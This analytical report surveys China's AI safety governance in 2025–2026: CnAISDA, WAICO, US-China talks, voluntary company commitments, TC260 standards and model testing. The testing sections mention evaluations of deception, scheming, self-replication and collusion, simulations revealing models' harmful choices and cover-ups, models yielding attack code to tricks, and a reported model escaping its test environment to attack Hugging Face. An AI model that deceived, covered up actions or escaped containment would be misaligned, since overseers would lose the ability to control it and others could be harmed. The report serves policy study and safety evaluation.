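At WAIC 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. That September, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The article argued that the Cyberspace Administration would confine itself to domestic rules and let the new organisation represent China and its allies abroad.

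On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. By August it had 38 members, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

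So far, though, the prediction has failed. CnAISDA held its closed-door dialogue two days after the signing, and the organisers' report said it would strengthen its exchanges with safety research institutions around the world. WAICO was not yet fully operational in November, when China became the first member to ratify the agreement. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO will focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in developing countries.

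The two bodies also have different roles. WAICO's members are states, so it cannot be China's counterpart to the British or American institute. It is much better placed than CnAISDA to carry out the Paris initiative's capacity-building, because governments can promise money and infrastructure. But the initiative gave the UN the central role. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which draws on the Chinese news outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system.

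Geopolitechs was more accurate about political attention. In a speech to the 2026 conference, Xi Jinping presented WAICO and called it a milestone in the history of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). No Chinese leader has given CnAISDA that kind of public backing.

China's expert contacts abroad do not all go through CnAISDA either. A UN-promoted network of centres for AI capacity-building began work in Geneva that month, and its founding members include a centre at Fudan University, which does not belong to CnAISDA. A Chinese diplomat congratulated the centre on its founding membership, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026).

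### Government talks with the United States

The most important channel for AI safety between China and the United States in 2026 has been talks between the two governments. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since a single round in May 2024 (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In September, Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report on trade talks, covers the AI discussion in one sentence at the end.

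The agenda has since become more specific. On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, and that the US expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the two sides had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

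None of these accounts describes CnAISDA as taking part in the talks. People close to it, such as Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu's centre at Tsinghua, and Sun Chenghao, a research fellow there, appear only as commentators. Sun told Lim and Kok that the alert system could become the first US–China mechanism for managing an AI crisis. He wanted it to have named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. Concordia AI notes that such Chinese expert opinion is not government policy but helps shape debate in China.

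Some of CnAISDA's leaders can pass ideas to both governments through unofficial talks between Fu's centre and American think tanks, which predate the association and are separate from it. Such talks can last longer than official ones. By July 2026, one American expert, R. David Edelman, had taken part in a dialogue of this kind for seven years, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

The planned exchange on testing before release is the most likely place for CnAISDA to gain a role, though Beijing could call on CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab directly.

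## Model testing and company safety commitments

There is no public record of CnAISDA testing an AI model. According to the Asia Society, the network does no testing itself, although several members do. Its main domestic product is a set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. CAICT had most of the text ready before CnAISDA launched in Paris.

### What the companies promised

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) came from the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a trade body for which CAICT acts as secretariat. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the commitments on 24 December 2024. CnAISDA's members issued a revised version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at their Shanghai plenary in July 2025. It has seven parts, up from six in the original.

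| Commitment | What signatories promised in 2024 | Change in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A safety team with a named leader, self-set risk baselines, and precautions for open-source releases | None of substance |
| Testing | Attacks by in-house testers before a model's release or update | None of substance |
| Data | Checks for poisoned training data, and encryption of operational data | None of substance |
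| Infrastructure | Regular penetration tests and a plan for incidents | None of substance |
| Transparency | Public information on a model's abilities, limits and risks | None of substance |
| Frontier research | Study of bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots | Drops these in favour of misuse in high-risk settings |
| International cooperation | – | New: exchange of experience with other countries, and public education |

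The commitments give companies a lot of discretion. Each firm sets its own "realistic" baselines, and the text provides no penalty for ignoring them. The testing commitment prioritizes fields such as education, healthcare and finance but does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, so a company could meet it without testing for any catastrophic risk.

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) emphasised how similar the Chinese companies' commitments are to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers made around the Seoul summit in May 2024. Concordia AI also saw similarities, but noted that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on thresholds for critical risks. Without a threshold, a company has no obligation to take any particular action after a bad test result.

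Concordia AI thought the 2025 revision put slightly more weight on frontier safety, though the revision does not specify which frontier risks it means. The wording of the sixth commitment supports a less favorable view, because it omits the 2024 version's one phrase about AI that people might fail to control. The omission is odd for a body whose best-known scientists warn about this risk. In February 2026, AIIA partly filled the gap with separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, which 13 companies signed, according to Concordia AI.

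CnAISDA plays a small part in this work. The preamble to the 2025 framework names CAICT as the leader, and CAICT runs the framework's website with AIIA. In its report *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT (2026) describes the framework as a release it led and does not credit CnAISDA.

### Who signed, and who complied

Accounts differ on which companies took part in the second round. Concordia AI reported that Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE had joined the original 17 companies. Singer and colleagues wrote in AI Frontiers that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent".

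The published lists support Concordia AI. DeepSeek is on the 2024 list, but it is easy to miss in the English translation, which calls it "Beijing DeepQuest". In January 2026 CAICT counted 22 signatories, the original 17 plus five newcomers, so apparently nobody had withdrawn. The confusion probably comes from the July 2025 framework, whose published text names no company signatories, so Alibaba and Tencent are missing from it as well as DeepSeek. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, is a more interesting absence because it was neither among the first 17 signatories nor among the five that joined later.

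There is little evidence of compliance. CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on topics such as their safety teams and testing data. It referred them to the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged them to share their own methods for evaluating risk. By July, 18 companies had disclosed some information, which CAICT summarised as 43 practices. Concordia AI found these too generic to show much about what any one company does.

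The disclosures are also the companies' own descriptions. CAICT lists trial environments and work with third parties as future ways to verify them, which implies that nobody was systematically checking them in January 2026. Three Chinese firms signed the Seoul commitments, and according to the AI Frontiers article, none had fulfilled them by October 2025, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too.

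Some companies took safety steps in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI reported that ByteDance, whose cloud arm was an original signatory, had created a safety department, and that Zhipu, another signatory, had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. It also reported curbs on cyber offence at Kimi, whose developer had not signed the commitments as of January. Companies evidently have other reasons to act, so it is hard to attribute any of these steps to the commitments.

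### Shanghai AI Lab's warning lines

The most ambitious testing by a member came from Shanghai AI Lab. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, and the two then applied it to 18 leading models from China and abroad. Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers seven risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
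- AI research and development that runs outside human control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For each risk, the evaluators consider where a model is used, who or what could cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. For example, a model's ability to write attack code may be tolerable in a sealed laboratory but dangerous if the model has internet access.

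They then compare the results with two lines. The red line marks an intolerable level of risk, and the yellow line below it is an early warning. In the green zone, under the yellow line, developers can deploy a model routinely while continuing to monitor it. If the risk falls between the lines, they should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. If it crosses the red line, they should suspend development, deployment or both.

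*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) introduced the yellow line as an addition to company policies such as Anthropic's. Models below the line would need only basic testing, so evaluators could save the most rigorous work for models that might be dangerous. The paper says experts would first have to agree on what the risks are and where the lines should go. No such agreement existed in 2025, so the lab had to rely on its own judgement.

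None of the 18 models crossed a red line, and all fell into the green and yellow zones. A yellow result is still a warning, but the lab could not make other developers act on it.

The work brought Chinese testing closer to British and American practice. Chinese evaluators had done little on deception or on the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lab used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted the similarity in risks and methods. In AI Frontiers, Singer and colleagues called the tests a significant step forward but thought China's work remained far less developed than that of the United States and Britain. Their judgement carries more weight than Concordia AI's praise, because Concordia AI helped write the framework.

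Later work suggests that the results are out of date. Shanghai AI Lab and two partners built PACEbench, a more realistic hacking test in which a model must work through several connected machines with real defences. Seven leading models completed some simple tasks, but none got past defences such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat (summarised by Concordia AI in late 2025). Graylin and colleagues report that by the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

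Concordia AI has kept measuring the same kinds of risk on its own monitoring platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Three months later it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. That threshold may not be the same as the lab's red line, but the 2025 result is no longer a good guide to the best models.

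### Tests by other members

Xu Wei's crisis simulations at Tsinghua tested models' choices rather than their abilities. Each scenario pressured a model to trade off being helpful, being honest and avoiding harm. The 14,400 runs averaged 1,200 per model, enough to reveal patterns of harmful choices and cover-ups that would not be visible in a handful of conversations.

Concordia AI notes that some of the researchers came from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Andrew Yao leads both that institute and Xu's institute at Tsinghua, so the paper was more the work of researchers connected to Yao than a joint effort by the coalition. It appeared only a month after the Paris launch, so much of the research must have been under way before the launch.

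CAICT tests for more immediate dangers. In November 2025 it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, rating two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and the models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to trick them, according to Concordia AI.

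All three developers had signed the 2024 commitments, in which they agreed to test their models but not to reach a particular score. The results therefore don't prove that any of them broke a promise, but they do show that signing guarantees little about how a model will perform in tests.

CAICT's general safety benchmark, built with more than 30 organisations, draws on over a million test items. Version 2.0, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the first results of 2026 covered only AI agents that run on users' devices, and the test plans for the first half of the year included only part of the new list of risks. CAICT also usually publishes results without naming the models, as Concordia AI points out, so customers cannot use them to avoid unsafe ones.

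*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for frontier risks that Zeng Yi's group at the Institute of Automation helped produce. Graylin and colleagues' reports from WAIC link the benchmark to research on autonomous agents, AI in science, robots, and catastrophic and even existential risks. The paper's first affiliation is Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which is outside CnAISDA, so some of the most relevant Chinese work belongs only partly to the coalition.

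### The technical work shown in 2026

At CnAISDA's workshop in July 2026, Yao presented the Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Automation matters because new models come out faster than people can test them by hand, although automated evaluators can also miss some problems. Xu Wei also spoke on benchmarks, and Xue Lan discussed ways to assess a country's AI capability.

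Xu Jia, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, introduced a Safety Capability Maturity Model. Maturity models generally grade how well organisations carry out a practice, from improvised to routinely managed. A maturity model for AI safety could show whether a company has the people and procedures to find problems in its next model, which testing its current model cannot do. A company with excellent procedures on paper could still release a dangerous system.

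The Institute for AI International Governance lists the topics of these talks but gives no scores, grading levels or names of the models tested. It attributes the benchmark and the automated evaluation to "the Tsinghua team". CnAISDA said it would continue research on frontier safety evaluation, but for now it mainly gives its members a place to present their own research.

Elsewhere at the conference, Zhou Bowen proposed that Shanghai AI Lab combine tests of ability, safety, agent behaviour and tool use, and repeat them throughout a model's life. The lab's OpenCompass platform already covers hundreds of benchmarks. In the same set of reports by Graylin and colleagues, Triolo sees a division of labour emerging, with Shanghai building the technical infrastructure and Beijing deciding which risks to test for and why.

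### Where authority lies

None of this gives the testers power over a company. Authority over AI in China is spread across bodies that mostly do other things, as the Asia Society briefing sets out:

| Body | Main powers or duties | Part in frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Clears generative AI services for public use | Requires security assessments |
| Industry ministry | Industrial policy and technical standards | Oversees CAICT, which tests models |
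| Ministry of Public Security | Enforces rules on network security and cybercrime | Deals increasingly with weaknesses in AI systems |
| Technical Committee 260 (TC260) | Drafts national standards | Publishes the closest thing to an official list of frontier risks |
| CnAISDA | None over companies | Connects experts and testers |

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, is probably the best route for turning safety research into rules. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has updated it every September since. Version 2.0 introduced a system for grading risks and covers loss of control as well as misuse for cyberattacks and weapons. Geopolitechs argues that the Cyberspace Administration uses these updates to keep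 its influence while holding off on new binding laws.

In March 2026 TC260 created an AI safety working group led by Zhou. His vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, an institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating information security. At the first meeting Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

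The committee's priorities for 2026 were more practical. Concordia AI reports that they included security grading for AI applications, chatbots that imitate people, agents, safety guardrails and data protection. The list did not name weapons or loss of control, although standards for agents and guardrails could cover parts of both.

### How much influence CnAISDA has at home

In a June 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and colleagues thought the government had backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a role in international discussions. They left open how much influence it would have inside China. They proposed the following month's WAIC in Shanghai as an early "litmus test", in which they would look at how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed.

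Premier Li Qiang said that AI should always remain under human control, but Concordia AI found little new in the official summary of his speech. Revised company commitments followed, but they were still voluntary and vague. In October the same three authors concluded in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA had taken "little substantive action" on risks of global scale. They saw it more as a platform for talking to foreigners than as the supervision system the party had called for in 2024.

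Triolo was more positive after the 2026 conference. He thought foreign observers who kept looking for a single Chinese institute had perhaps asked the wrong question, because a network of specialised bodies was increasingly taking on the work. But he said China still had to turn these strengths into a trusted national capability for independent testing.

The Asia Society briefing is more critical and centres on an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test models lack power and the agencies with power lack the skill. It finds the same gap in the United States, where the federal testing centre cannot block a release either. But the American centre has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. CnAISDA seems to have good relations with Chinese developers, but the briefing finds no sign of testers working as closely with them.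 For now, the two countries may differ more in testers' access to models than in their legal power.

CnAISDA's own output may understate its members' role in writing AI rules, since they already have influence and may not need the association's name to use it. Zhou and CAICT's Wei Kai help to run the committee's safety group. A standard for generative AI safety, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists Tsinghua, the Institute of Automation and DeepSeek, apparently as drafters. CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for how companies should manage AI risks.

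The objection is right about the members, but it does not show that CnAISDA adds anything. CAICT's benchmark, the first company commitments and Zhou's ideas about warning lines all date from 2024, before the launch. Expert access also has limits. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that much of the academic debate on AI governance seemed to have little effect on policy. The following summer, Graylin reported in the Asia Society's conference reports that leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as compliance with government rules. If so, a binding requirement would change their behaviour more than another voluntary pledge.

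The maturity model could provide better evidence. TC260's priorities for 2026 also include a way to assess the maturity of companies' AI security capabilities, and Zhou leads both the committee's safety group and the laboratory that presented the model at CnAISDA's workshop. If the committee adopts something similar, work presented under the association's name will plausibly have become an official standard, though Zhou could have taken it to the committee without CnAISDA.
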